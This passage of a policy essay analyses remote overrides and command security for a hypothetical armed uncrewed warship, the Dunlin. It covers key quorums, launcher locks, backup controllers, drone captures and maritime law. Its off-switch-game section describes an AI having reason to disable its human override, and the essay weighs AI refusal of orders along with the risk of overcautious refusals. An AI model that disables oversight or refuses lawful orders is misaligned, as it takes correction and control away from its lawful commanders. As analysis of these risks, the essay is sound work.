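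**Return to service.** Fleet command restores the systems one at a time under supervision, leaving the launcher until last. It can't be certain that the ship is free of malware, which may survive in a part nobody checked, such as a pump controller. Officials told GAO in 2018 that programme offices might not know which industrial control systems their weapons contained. A ship that has recovered at sea should therefore probably go home with its launcher locked rather than finish its patrol. The navy would also need to find the laptop and check every other ship it had been taken aboard.

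### When an enemy takes the whole ship

Two incidents with Iran within a week in 2022 gave the US Navy early warning of the risk of physical capture. On 29 August, an Iranian Revolutionary Guard support ship tried to tow away a Saildrone Explorer, a small unarmed USV, in the Gulf. The US Navy sent a patrol ship and a helicopter, and Iran released the USV after four hours, according to a United States Institute of Peace (USIP) chronology.

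On 1 September the Iranian warship Jamaran pulled two more Explorers from the water in the Red Sea. NAVCENT's *U.S. Navy Statement on Iranian Incident in Red Sea* (2022) describes the Explorers as taking unclassified photographs in international waters. Two American destroyers followed the Jamaran until it released the Explorers the next morning, about 18 hours after seizing them (Navy Times, 2022). The cameras were missing when the vessels were returned. Al-Monitor (2022) reported that it was unclear whether the Iranians had taken the cameras or they had come loose as the vessels were brought on deck.

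Eighteen hours is long enough to copy a ship's storage or attach a hidden device. There is no public evidence that Iran did either, but a navy can't trust a returned ship until engineers have examined it. The ship should go through the same verification and key change as one that has been hacked.

On 8 September 2026 Iran captured a Dive-LD, an underwater vehicle made by Anduril, near the Strait of Hormuz. US Central Command said that the vehicle had malfunctioned and been "dead in the water for more than a day", according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military's Anduril Dive-LD drone was 'dead in the water'*. Anduril confirmed the loss to TWZ, whose *Everything We Know About The U.S. Navy's Submersible Drone Iran Just Captured* inferred that American forces had lost track of the vehicle, since they didn't destroy it. That is plausible, but they may instead have decided that it wasn't worth attacking.

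The next day Iran released a video that it said showed an American Saildrone on fire after an attack by the Revolutionary Guards. A US official replied that every Saildrone was "accounted for and fully operational" (Barrett, 2026, *US refutes claims that Iran captured Saildrone USV*). The evidence for the Dive-LD capture is much stronger, because both its maker and the US military acknowledged losing the vehicle.

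Central Command said the Dive-LD had collected no sensitive data and carried no classified sonar or radar. Anduril's founder posted that the company had designed it for places where capture was "an expected possibility" (quoted in Binnie, *Anduril confirms Iran captured UUV*). Both had reasons to play down the loss. The outside analyst Bryan Clark expected Iran to be able to copy the mechanical parts but said the software had built-in defences (Military Times, *Iran likely to reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone*, 2026). Panter and Falcone had warned in 2022 of a more serious danger, that a captured vessel could give an enemy a way into the fleet's networks.

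A ship can erase its secrets to limit what an enemy learns. Overwriting a four-terabyte drive at 500 megabytes per second takes more than two hours, by which time the captors may have cut the power. If everything on the drive is encrypted from the start, the ship only has to erase the encryption key, which takes a fraction of a second and leaves the data unreadable.

The Dive-LD shows a difficulty with this, because a vehicle with no power can't carry out an order to erase anything. Designers can instead store the key in memory that loses its contents when the power fails. But then an ordinary power fault would also leave the ship unable to read its own software, and Panter and Falcone expect such faults to be more of a problem without a crew. A small separate battery that preserved the key for 12 hours would be a reasonable compromise. The ship could restart after a brief fault, but if it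 was found after drifting without power for more than a day, the key would already be gone.

Sensors that detect boarding can trigger the erasure sooner, but then anyone who climbs aboard, including a curious fisherman, can disable the ship. Erasure can't hide the hull, the sensors or the way the ship behaved before its capture. Even after an erasure, fleet command should cancel the lost ship's certificate and plan as if the enemy had its trained models.

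### AI that finds software flaws

A recovered ship is safe only until someone uses the same flaw again or finds another, and AI is making flaws quicker to find. Anthropic said in June 2026 that other public models could find the same minor flaws as its Fable 5. If that was right, intruders already have access to such tools. The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December suggest that the strongest unreleased models can find much more serious flaws, including ones that experts have missed.

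A navy has some advantages in using these tools, because it can demand the source code from its suppliers and have an AI search every version before the ship sails. An enemy may have to work from a captured copy, or from none if the ship erased its key in time. But the navy has to repair every serious flaw without breaking anything else, because the enemy needs only one it can use. Officials on one weapons programme told GAO in 2018 that they were supposed to install repairs within 21 days, but that full testing could take months. Some deployed systems could receive repairs only when they returned to particular locations.

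These delays matter more as attackers get faster. Suppose a supplier releases a repair, and the Dunlin receives it 90 days later. If an enemy needs 30 days to work out from the repair how to attack the old version, the ship is exposed for 60 days. If AI cuts that to one day, the ship is exposed for 89 days. Getting the repair to the ship in 14 days would then reduce the exposure to 13 days. A navy that already has a backlog of known flaws would therefore gain more from using AI to test repairs faster than from using it to find more flaws.

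## Designing an override that one hostile holder cannot exploit

Faster repairs give an intruder less time to exploit a flaw, but no repair removes the override, because the navy installed it deliberately. Anyone who gains control of it can use it just as the lawful command would. A navy can leave a remote override off its ships, or it can keep one and design it so that no single holder can do much damage with it.

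### Whether to keep a remote override

A remote override is worth keeping if it prevents more expected losses than it causes. Suppose the Dunlin has a 4% chance each year of a software error serious enough to lose the ship, and operators with an override would correct 80% of such errors in time. The override then prevents an expected loss of 0.04 × 0.8, or 0.032 ships a year. Suppose it also adds a 0.5% chance each year that a hostile party will take control through it. If that party can take control of only the Dunlin, the expected loss is 0.005 ships a year, and the navy should keep the override. If the party can take control of ten ships, the expected loss is 0.05 ships a year, and the navy would do better without it. The break-even point is a little over six ships.

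These numbers are invented, and the comparison is between the benefit to one ship and the harm to ten. That is fair if each ship's override adds its own 0.5% risk to the whole group, as it might if every ship carried a copy of the same secret key. If ten ships with overrides shared a single 0.5% risk, the overrides would save 0.32 ships a year and cause the loss of 0.05. The navy would lose fewer ships on average than it would without overrides, but it would still run a small risk of losing all ten at once.

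A takeover can also be worse than losing the ship. A ship with faulty software may sink or drift, but an enemy in control of the Dunlin could bring its missiles within range of the destroyer. If the navy considers a takeover as bad as losing ten ships, the override fails the test even if it can control only the Dunlin.

The 80% figure depends on how quickly errors develop. *Navigating the Uncharted Waters* (Arnaoot, 2025) gives the example of a vessel moving at 10 metres per second with a laser sensor that has a range of 100 metres. If another vessel approaches head-on at the same speed, the two will collide five seconds after the sensor detects it. An officer watching over a satellite link would barely have time to notice. Onboard software has to prevent collisions like this, so a remote override is more useful against slower errors, such as searching the wrong area or following a neutral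 ship as if it were hostile.

A navy can decide on each override power separately. It could reasonably keep the ability to stop a ship remotely, since that prevents many kinds of loss, but give up the ability to replace the ship's software remotely. Remote replacement would give an intruder almost complete control, and software changes can usually wait until the ship is in port.

### The off-switch game

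An override is useful only if the AI lets people use it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studied when an AI would have a reason to allow this. In the game, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once without human oversight, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

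Suppose the Dunlin's planning software has to choose whether to chase a contact. It estimates a 70% chance that the chase is worth 10 points to the navy and a 30% chance that it does 20 points of harm. Chasing at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1 point on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the software waits for an officer who knows which case is true, the officer allows the good chase and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10, or 7 points on average. Letting the officer keep the power to switch the software off is therefore worth 6 points more than chasing at once.

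Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the robot's gain from waiting for a person's decision as Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0), where U is the value of the action, π(U) is the chance that the person allows it, and E is the average over everything the robot thinks possible. They prove that if the person always chooses correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is above zero when the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot certain of its objective gains nothing by waiting, and has a reason to disable the switch if it expects the person to make mistakes.

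People make mistakes, and "The Off-Switch Game" gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. When the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting for the person's decision is Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C). Here π′ measures how much more willing the person becomes to allow an action as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting becomes more attractive as the robot's uncertainty grows and less attractive as the person's judgement worsens.

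The game assumes that the switch's holder is friendly, but its formula can also be applied to a hostile one. A hostile holder is more likely to allow an action the more harm it does, so π′ is negative, which makes the gain from waiting negative too.

In the Dunlin example, a hostile holder would allow the bad chase and stop the good one, making waiting worth −6 points. If q is the chance that the holder is hostile, waiting is worth 7 − 13q points, which beats acting at once as long as q is below about 46%. An override that can only allow or stop an action is therefore worth respecting even when the navy has serious doubts about who holds it. The navy has to be more certain about the holder if the override can do more. For example, if a hostile holder could also turn the ship against its own side, at a loss of 100 points, q would have to be below about 5.6%.

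Designers should do this calculation before the ship sails, rather than have the ship do it at sea. If a ship disabled its override whenever a hostile holder seemed likely, an enemy could fake signs of a stolen key and cut off the lawful command. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed a related problem, that a robot able to learn what people want from another source may prefer to disable its off switch, learn more and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an AI with a settled goal tends to treat human override as a hindrance, whatever that goal is, and that uncertainty about the goal can reverse this only under conditions like those of the off-switch game.

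Some later work relies less on the AI's uncertainty. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI repeatedly chooses between acting and asking, and learns from rewards when to ask. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adds rewards meant to keep the switch working. These methods could make an AI more willing to accept a stop, but they would help a thief with the right key as much as the lawful command, so keeping the switch out of hostile hands is a separate problem.

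### Requiring several approvals

Quorum approval makes a single stolen key much less useful. Suppose the destroyer, the shore station and fleet command each hold one key to the Dunlin. Each key has a 5% chance of being in hostile hands, and each holder has a 90% chance of being able to reach the ship when needed. Assuming these chances are independent, the results depend on how many approvals the ship requires.

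| Rule | Chance that a hostile party can give the order | Chance that the lawful command can give it |
|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 5% | 90% |
| Any one of three | 14.3% | 99.9% |
| Any two of three | 0.725% | 97.2% |
| All three | 0.0125% | 72.9% |

The two-of-three rule is better than a single holder both at preventing a takeover and at keeping the override available to the lawful command. A takeover requires at least two compromised keys, and the chance of that is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.725%. The lawful command can lose contact with one holder and still give the order. Requiring all three keys makes a takeover much less likely still, but more than a quarter of the time the lawful command would be unable to act.

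Shared weaknesses remove much of this benefit. Suppose there is also a 3% chance of a flaw that exposes all three keys, perhaps because the holders use the same signing device. The chance of a takeover under the two-of-three rule rises to 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.00725, or about 3.7%. Requiring all three approvals would lower it only to about 3%. The navy would then gain more by buying one of the signing devices from a different maker than by requiring a third approval.

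If all three holders can be reached only through one satellite network that works 90% of the time, no quorum rule can make the override available more than 90% of the time. At least one holder therefore needs a separate route, such as the destroyer's radio.

The ship itself has to check each approval. If a computer ashore collected the three approvals and signed one order for the ship, an intruder would need only that computer's key. The holders also need independent information. Three honest officers looking at the same false radar picture may all approve a bad order. If all three answer to one admiral, the quorum gives little protection against that admiral. A navy worried about misuse by its own commanders could give one key to an official outside the naval chain of command.

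Collecting approvals takes time, which is a serious problem for urgent orders. Annett and Giordano (2025) argue in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* that people must be able to intervene in military AI immediately. They also give three groups different oversight jobs. Designers build in the basic rules, commanders set the mission's limits, and supervisors in the field can override or halt the system. This suggests using a quorum for decisions that can wait, such as changing the Dunlin's limits or installing software, while leaving urgent stops to one person.

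### The precedent of nuclear weapon locks

The United States has long had to keep weapons usable by its lawful command but useless to anyone who merely possesses them. Bellovin (2004), a computer security researcher, describes the permissive action link as a cryptographic combination lock on a nuclear weapon. It guards against enemy countries, terrorists, American troops disloyal or under pressure, and allies. Allies were the original worry because the United States kept some weapons on their territory. The order to install the locks dates from June 1962.

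*When your security is too secure*, a 2025 post to a cryptography mailing list, explains that the planners also feared Warsaw Pact forces might overrun a base before its defenders could use or remove the weapons. Senior generals disliked the order because they thought it showed that President Kennedy distrusted the military. Naval officers might react the same way to a lock on the Dunlin's launcher, even if the navy's real concern was an enemy boarding party.

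The Dunlin's designers could separate possession of its missiles from permission to fire them by giving fleet command a code that the launcher requires. Capturing the ship or stealing the destroyer's key would then not be enough to fire the missiles. The lock must also be hard to remove. Bellovin quotes a weapons designer who compared bypassing a permissive action link to taking out a patient's tonsils from the wrong end. Some newer links reportedly encrypt information that the weapon needs in order to detonate properly, so cutting out the lock doesn't leave a working weapon. Engineers could similarly encrypt the data a missile needs before launch.

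This precedent is limited because, according to an article on the defence website War on the Rocks, these links mainly protect weapons in transit and storage, before the president authorises their use. Once the code has been sent, the link no longer prevents misuse. The article also argues that no command system can combine tight control with the flexibility that war requires. This problem would be worse for the Dunlin, since a navy might want its missiles ready throughout a ten-day patrol. The lock would protect little if fleet command released the code on the first day, but jamming could block the code if fleet command waited until an attack began.

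If officers think a code will stop them from firing in time, they have a reason to choose one that everyone knows. This is a danger with any lock, and it is illustrated by the well-known story that the launch code for American nuclear missiles was once eight zeros. The story is poor evidence about permissive action links, however, because it confuses them with other systems for controlling a weapon's use, as Bellovin (2004) argues in *The secret code is 00000000*.

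### Giving each key less power

A navy can also reduce the damage from a stolen key by limiting what each key controls. The Dunlin could have separate keys for stopping, steering and firing. To sail the ship to a distant target and attack it, a hostile party would need both the steering and firing keys. If each has an independent 5% chance of being stolen, the chance of both being stolen is 0.25%. But if the target is already within missile range, the firing key alone is enough. The separation also fails if operators keep all the keys on the same console, because an intruder who breaks into it gets them all.

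Permissions can also expire. Fleet command might allow the destroyer to approve targets for only six hours of the patrol, or 2.5% of it. A stolen firing key would be useless the rest of the time. However, a patient thief could wait for those six hours, which would probably be when the fleet was in or near a battle.

Geographic bounds restrict where the ship may go and where it may fire. For example, the launcher could stay locked unless the ship is inside its patrol area, and the missiles could accept only targets within a certain distance of that area. The everyday steering key should not allow changes to the bounds, because anyone who stole it could then move them. Like the keep-out zone, the bounds fail if the ship has a false position, which could unlock the launcher outside the patrol area or keep it locked inside.

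### Mission orders approved before departure

A navy can approve a whole plan in advance, instead of limiting each order separately, and make the ship refuse to depart from it. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) describes such a method, developed at the US Naval Postgraduate School with the defence company Raytheon. Planners divide a mission into phases and write the plan in a structured language that people and software can read. Each phase ends in success, failure or an exception, for example when continuing would break a mission constraint. The plan states what the vehicle does next in each case.

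The Dunlin's mission might have six phases: sail to the patrol area, search it, follow a contact, ask permission to attack, attack and return home. If each phase has three possible endings, planners can check all 18 before the ship sails. They can confirm, for instance, that every route to an attack includes the request for permission. A phase that repeats, such as a search, also needs a limit on time, fuel or the number of attempts, or the ship might never leave it.

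This preference for simple plans comes from the school's earlier experiments. Its first underwater vehicle, Phoenix, ran software modelled on how a submarine commander reasons. The software worked at sea, but the researchers realised they could not, in general, prove such software correct for a given mission. For Phoenix's successor, Aries, they used simpler logic with a fixed set of steps and proved its missions correct by going through every possible outcome.

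One of their scenarios shows why the permission phase matters. An enemy makes a hospital ship transmit signals like those of a warship. Uncrewed vehicles that react immediately attack it, but vehicles whose orders require a person to confirm the target's identity do not. Requiring confirmation protects against this simple deception, though a person who sees only the same false signals could still confirm the wrong target.

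The navy could also limit the override by letting the shore station choose only among the branches of the approved plan. Someone who stole the station's key could send the Dunlin home early or tell it to search again, but could not send it to a new destination. Fleet command would need a quorum to sign a new plan. The drawback is that the shore station couldn't respond alone to anything the planners had not foreseen.

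Brutzman and colleagues recognise that an enemy who captures a vehicle and disables its safety locks can make it attack without valid orders. A secure record of all genuine orders would help the navy prove afterwards that it had not ordered the attack, but would not prevent it. They also recognise that a single lost message, particularly one that gives permission, can invalidate every later step. The evidence for the method is limited. In 2020 the group had demonstrated the rescue of a sailor overboard in simulation and was still calling for demonstrations of its other missions.

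### A backup controller that nobody can update remotely

Most of these limits exist in software, so someone who can replace the software can remove them. As a safeguard, Arnaoot proposes adding a second, simpler controller as a backup. It monitors the main controller, which normally runs the vessel. If the main controller stops sending data at the required rate, or sends orders that look dangerous, the backup cuts off the main controller's power, takes over, and steers for the nearest safe point where people can collect or repair the vessel. It also alerts the control station.

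The backup accepts new software only through a physical port, and a strong barrier separates it from the main controller. Someone who breaks into the Dunlin over the satellite link could therefore alter the main controller but not the backup. If the altered software steered the ship towards neutral waters, the backup would take over.

The same proposal lets remote operators take control and disengage any control system on board. If "any" includes the backup, an intruder with an operator's credentials could simply switch it off instead of having to update it. The remote override should therefore work only on the main controller. An operator could still stop or redirect the Dunlin within its limits, but someone would have to visit the ship to switch off the backup.

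This makes false alarms harder to fix, because nobody ashore can correct the backup. An enemy might also deliberately trigger the backup. If both controllers used the same GPS receiver, a false position could make the backup take over as if the main controller had strayed, and the ship would head for a safe point the enemy might know. The backup therefore needs its own position sensors. It should also contain as little software as possible, since any flaw will remain until an engineer can next work on the ship.

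None of these protections works equally well against a stolen key, a hostile supplier and a lost link.

| Protection | Stolen key | Hostile supplier | Lost link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quorum approval | Strong if the keys are independent | Weak if the supplier's software counts the approvals | May block lawful orders |
| Separate keys | Thief gains only one power | Weak, because an update could merge the powers | Little effect |
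| Expiring permissions | Limits how long the thief has | Weak if the supplier's software checks the time | Lawful permissions expire too |
| Geographic bounds | Strong if the stolen key can't change them | Strong only if separate hardware enforces them | Keep working if the ship knows its position |
| Approved mission orders | Strong unless the thief can sign a new plan | Planners check the plan, not the software that carries it out | Ship continues, but waits at any phase that needs permission |
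| Backup controller | Catches dangerous steering, but not a plausible false order | Strong if another supplier made it | Keeps working |

A hostile supplier is the hardest of the three to guard against, because it may have written the software that enforces the limits. The navy's best response is to put the most important limits in the launcher lock and the backup controller, and to buy both from a different supplier. Both designs also have to be simple enough for the navy's own engineers to check.

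### Should the ship refuse unlawful orders?

All these limits can fail at once, or the lawful command itself may give a criminal order. The ship's AI could then be the last thing able to prevent an attack. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in government should be designed to refuse illegal orders. It mainly concerns future systems that can do anything a human expert can do on a computer, so the argument applies better to a general AI planning the Dunlin's mission than to the software that steers the ship.

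Their case begins with why people obey the law. An official who commits a crime may go to prison or be sued, and many officials also think breaking the law is wrong. An AI loyal only to its superior, which they call an "AI henchman", would have no reason to obey the law except to keep its superior out of trouble. Like Davidson and colleagues, they worry that such AI would make it easier for a leader to seize power.

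An article in Lawfare illustrates the point with a hypothetical case from a US Supreme Court dissent, in which a president orders Navy commandos to kill a political rival. The commandos would have a legal duty to refuse. If the president sent the order to the Dunlin instead, nothing aboard would be required to refuse it unless the designers had given the ship an equivalent rule.

The main objection is that such an AI may resist its rightful commanders by mistake. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) warns that an overcautious weapon could refuse to attack a lawful target and endanger allies relying on it. The law of war is also hard to apply, because an attack can be unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and there is no agreed formula for weighing the two.

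Countries also disagree about when a soldier should refuse an order. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, explain that an American soldier may disobey only a clearly unlawful order, while German practice also requires orders to respect human dignity and serve a military purpose. A ship sold to both navies would need two sets of rules for refusing orders.

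O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how sure an AI must be that an order is illegal before it refuses. It could predict how a court would rule, but many legal questions about military operations never reach a court. The US president can also issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, and an AI's refusal might conflict with that power. If one judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every such AI, that judge would hold a kind of override over all of them. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest having a panel of randomly chosen judges settle these disputes first.

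Grimal and Pollard go further, proposing that an AI reject even a lawful order if human error lies behind it, including motives such as revenge. Several separate components would each check one aspect of the order before the AI refused. They compare this to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which corrects a pilot's mistake, but note that a malfunctioning one led to the grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX fleet. Judging motives seems unwise for a ship like the Dunlin, because the short signed message it receives contains almost no evidence of the sender's state of mind.

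The number of wrongly refused orders also depends on how many orders the AI receives. Suppose operators send a fleet 200 orders to fire during a war, and two of them are unlawful or come from a hostile party. If the AI refuses 90% of bad orders and 1% of good ones, it will prevent about two bad attacks and block about two good ones. Many governments might accept that, depending on what the good attacks were for. If the AI applied the same test to 10,000 steering orders, including two bad ones, it would wrongly refuse about 100, and some of those refusals could cause accidents.

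A ship's refusal is therefore easier to defend when the order is to fire rather than to steer, and when refusal is limited to a few clear cases rather than covering the whole of the law. The Dunlin could refuse to fire at a ship that correctly identifies itself as part of the Dunlin's fleet, or at one that its camera model classifies as a hospital ship. It would report the reason, and two of the three key holders could overrule it, so the rightful command could correct a mistaken refusal but a thief with one key could not override the ship. An enemy could still exploit the rule by painting a missile boat to look like a hospital ship, which would at least delay the Dunlin's attack on it.

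### Accepting every order to stop

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible AI, which lets legitimate authorities correct it or shut it down, from a submissive one, which obeys anyone. It calls combining corrigibility with limits on misuse an unsolved problem. A warship can avoid part of this problem if its AI may refuse to fire but must always accept a properly signed order to stop, even if the order seems suspicious. The AI then can't use its own judgement to justify continuing an attack.

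The rule would also help a hostile party that wants the ship to stop. If any one of the three holders can stop the Dunlin, the lawful command can do so 99.9% of the time, but a hostile party has a 14.3% chance of being able to do so too. An enemy could halt the ship before boarding it, or lock its launcher as missiles approached the destroyer.

A method for analysing ship controls helps to find such problems. *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (Sahay, Sepulveda Estay and colleagues, 2022) applies it to a ballast pump, which moves water in and out of tanks to keep the ship balanced. A command can be dangerous if the pump receives it, if the pump doesn't receive it, if it comes too early or too late, or if it lasts too long or ends too soon. The same is true of a stop order. The Dunlin could be in danger if it stops in a shipping lane, if jamming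 blocks the order, if the order arrives after the launch, or if the ship stays stopped for days.

These cases suggest that a stop order should sometimes shut down only some of the ship's systems. An order to stop attacking could lock the launcher but leave navigation and collision avoidance running. An order to stop moving could make the ship leave the traffic lane before slowing down, and keep enough engine power to move away from an approaching boat. An enemy with one stolen key could then still interrupt the mission, but would find it harder to capture the ship.

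A stop order also needs a time limit. A stop from one holder might last an hour unless a second holder confirmed it. After that hour, the ship could resume its patrol, with the launcher locked until two holders agreed to unlock it. A thief could send another stop order every hour, so the other two holders need to be able to revoke the stolen key together. If each is reachable 90% of the time, they could do so immediately in 81% of cases. In the rest, the ship would stay stopped until both could reach it.

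A navy that relies on the Dunlin to defend other ships may consider even a one-hour interruption too dangerous. It could require two approvals to lock the launcher, which would cut a hostile party's chance of disarming the ship from 14.3% to 0.725%. But the lawful command would then fail to stop a mistaken attack about once in 36 attempts, compared with once in 1,000 when any one holder can lock the launcher.

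## Law, procurement and agreements between states

No treaty settles whether one key holder or two should be able to lock the Dunlin's launcher. Existing rules mostly require that somebody command an armed ship and be able to stop its weapons. They contain little about keys, updates or suppliers, so a navy has to cover most of those in its contracts.

### The American directive

The 2012 version of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons called for weapons robust enough to minimise failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The 2023 version replaced this phrase with "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". The new wording is broader, because someone can interfere with the Dunlin by jamming its radio without taking control of it. Both versions require "appropriate" anti-tamper mechanisms, and the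 2023 version also requires technologies and data sources that the relevant staff can audit. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, links this addition to the difficulty of explaining what deep learning systems do.

The directive requires "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". It also requires a weapon to break off an attack or request operator input if it can't complete the attack within the time and area its commander intended. This could stop a hijacker from firing the Dunlin's missiles outside its patrol area, unless the hijacker had already changed that area.

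The directive does not specify who should hold these powers, how many people must approve an order or whether a supplier may keep a key. Its strictest procedure requires three senior officials to approve a weapon before development and again before it enters service. This review would not apply to the Dunlin, because an operator selects each target. It would normally apply if a commander wanted to let the ship choose its own targets. However, supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels are exempt if they target objects rather than people, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in an emergency. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, points out that the directive binds only the Defense Department.

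The White House's June 2026 memorandum called for AI that is controllable and protected from unauthorised interference (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). Its 90-day deadline for updating the weapons directive passed in early September, but no new version appears to be public. The Pentagon did revise its targeting doctrine in April, and the revision envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If practice follows the doctrine, operators will only be able to veto the AI's actions, and jamming can stop them from doing so.

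### Whether an uncrewed vessel is a warship

Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces, carries that state's markings, is commanded by a commissioned officer, and is "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". The definition matters because warships have rights in war that other vessels don't, such as the right to stop and search merchant ships or enforce a blockade.

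Lawyers disagree about whether the crew has to be on board. *From technology to law* accepts that an uncrewed boat can be a ship and that an officer elsewhere can command it, but argues that "manned" requires people aboard. On this view an armed sea drone is a weapon, similar in some ways to a naval mine. RSIS (2024) doubts that such drones are even ships, because article 94 of the convention requires ships to have crews.

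The US Navy's legal handbook takes the opposite position, that a warship's captain and crew can both work remotely. Cheema and Sarandinaki (2024), US Navy lawyers writing in a personal capacity, defend this reading in *The Warship's Remote Operator*. They argue that the crew rule exists to keep warships under state control and military discipline, and that a remote crew can serve this purpose too. They add that an uncrewed ship carries weapons but is not itself a weapon. The *Newport Manual*, a 2025 guide to the law of naval warfare, also accepts remote crews, but treats the explosive boats used by Russia and Ukraine as weapons.

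A witness told the UK Parliament that UNCLOS doesn't mention autonomous vessels because its drafters did not have them in mind, and pointed to the general rules for interpreting treaties. Those rules are based on both the ordinary meaning of the words and the treaty's purpose, so each side can use them. The argument from purpose seems stronger for the Dunlin, since a naval officer on the destroyer commands it and approves every target. It would be weaker for a fully autonomous ship, because software can't hold an officer's commission.

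Who holds the override can affect a ship's legal status. The US Navy's experimental vessels Ranger and Mariner reportedly sailed with a civilian captain aboard and a large red button that stopped the ship and gave the captain manual control. Cheema and Sarandinaki think this arrangement makes it harder to claim that a distant naval officer commands the ship. A ship under civilian command would be a naval auxiliary, which can refuel warships but may not fight as a warship. A navy that let a supplier's staff run the Dunlin from shore would face a similar problem.

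### Mutiny on a ship with no crew

The closest traditional equivalent of a hijacked AI is a mutinous crew. If a warship's crew mutinies, takes over the ship and commits piracy, Article 102 of UNCLOS treats those acts as the acts of a private ship. Other states' warships may then seize the ship on the high seas.

The rule is hard to apply to an uncrewed ship. Petrig observes that UNCLOS was written on the assumption that ships have people on board. An intruder with a stolen key is not a crew member. If remote operators count as crew, as the United States maintains, a disloyal operator on the destroyer could arguably mutiny remotely. But piracy also requires "private ends", so the article would not cover an operator or intruder working for an enemy government.

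Article 103 defines a pirate ship partly by the intentions of whoever is in "dominant control" of it. That phrase could describe a hijacker ashore, but the attack would still have to meet the definition of piracy.

### A hijacked ship fires on a neutral

Suppose country A is at war with country B, and someone takes control of A's Dunlin and fires one of its four missiles at a frigate from neutral country C, killing ten sailors. Under the general rules of state responsibility, who is responsible depends on who gave the order.

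| Who made the Dunlin fire | State responsible for the attack |
|---|---|
| Officers of B's navy or intelligence service | B |
| Private hackers | B, if it directed or controlled the attack or later adopted it as its own |
| A's own officer, on duty but disobeying orders | A |
| An employee of a foreign supplier | The supplier's home state, if it was behind the act |
| Nobody, because the software made an error | Probably A, which sent the ship out armed |

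Even if B carried out the attack, A may be responsible for failing to prevent it or warn of it. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for damage to British warships from mines in Albanian waters, because Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned anyone. If A's fleet command learned on the second day of the patrol that someone had copied a key, and said nothing until the attack on the fifth, C would have a strong claim against A.

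A may also struggle to prove that the Dunlin was hijacked. The ship's log would show an order with a valid signature from A's own shore station, as it would if A had attacked deliberately. A cancellation notice sent before the attack would help A, and so would letting C's experts examine the ship, though the examination could expose military secrets.

C's frigate may fire on the Dunlin to stop the attack, whoever controls it. The Dunlin has three missiles left, and sinking it would kill nobody. The frigate's right to fire ends when the danger ends, for example if A regains control, locks the launcher and can show that it has done so.

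Attacking A's other ships is much harder to justify, because the law of self-defence requires an attack that is under way or, on many readings, imminent. If C knows that A's 20 Dunlins share a key, C's captains have good reason to fear the other 19, but a ship's type alone would not justify attacking it. A could reduce the risk of a mistake by ordering all its Dunlins to lock their launchers and keep away from C's ships.

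To use force against B in self-defence, C would need evidence that B was behind the attack. In 1987, for example, a missile hit the Sea Isle City, a tanker under the American flag, and American forces destroyed Iranian oil platforms in response. The International Court of Justice found in 2003 that the United States had not proved that Iran fired the missile. Tracing a cyber attack can take weeks, and by then C would find it harder to argue that it needed to use force to defend itself. It would probably have to rely on diplomacy, sanctions and a claim for compensation.

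### The code for autonomous merchant ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, has more detailed rules on remote control, but they are for merchant ships. Its voluntary *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), adopted in May, has applied to cargo ships since 1 July. It excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026) forecasts that a mandatory version will be adopted in 2030 and enter into force in 2032. Several delegations called that unrealistic and suggested 2036, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*.

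Under the code, a human master should always be responsible for the ship and able to intervene, though the master may be ashore if nobody is aboard. Only one master should be responsible at a time, and two places should not be able to control the ship at once. The override for the navigation system should be simple to use, independent of that system, and immediate. These priorities make sense for a cargo ship about to hit a ferry. On a warship, they would suit an order to stop but not an order that needs quorum approval.

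The code's cyber security provisions cover some of the dangers a navy faces. Data should come from "authorized authenticated sources". If an intruder compromises the control centre, a separate mechanism should cut it off, and the ship should enter a fallback state or pass to another control location. The centre should regain control only after somebody has confirmed that it is secure. The code doesn't specify who should operate the cut-off. If someone can trigger it remotely, an intruder could steal this override too.

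The code also calls for an extra survey after major changes, including software updates that may affect security, and for operating records that go back at least 30 days. A navy could adopt both rules for the Dunlin. The survey would give it a formal occasion to check a supplier's update, and the records would cover the whole ten-day patrol. *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Friedman, 2026), which is based on a late draft of the code, criticises it for concentrating on threats to autonomous ships and neglecting the harm such ships could do to others, for example by interfering with a coastal state's communications.

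### What a contract can buy

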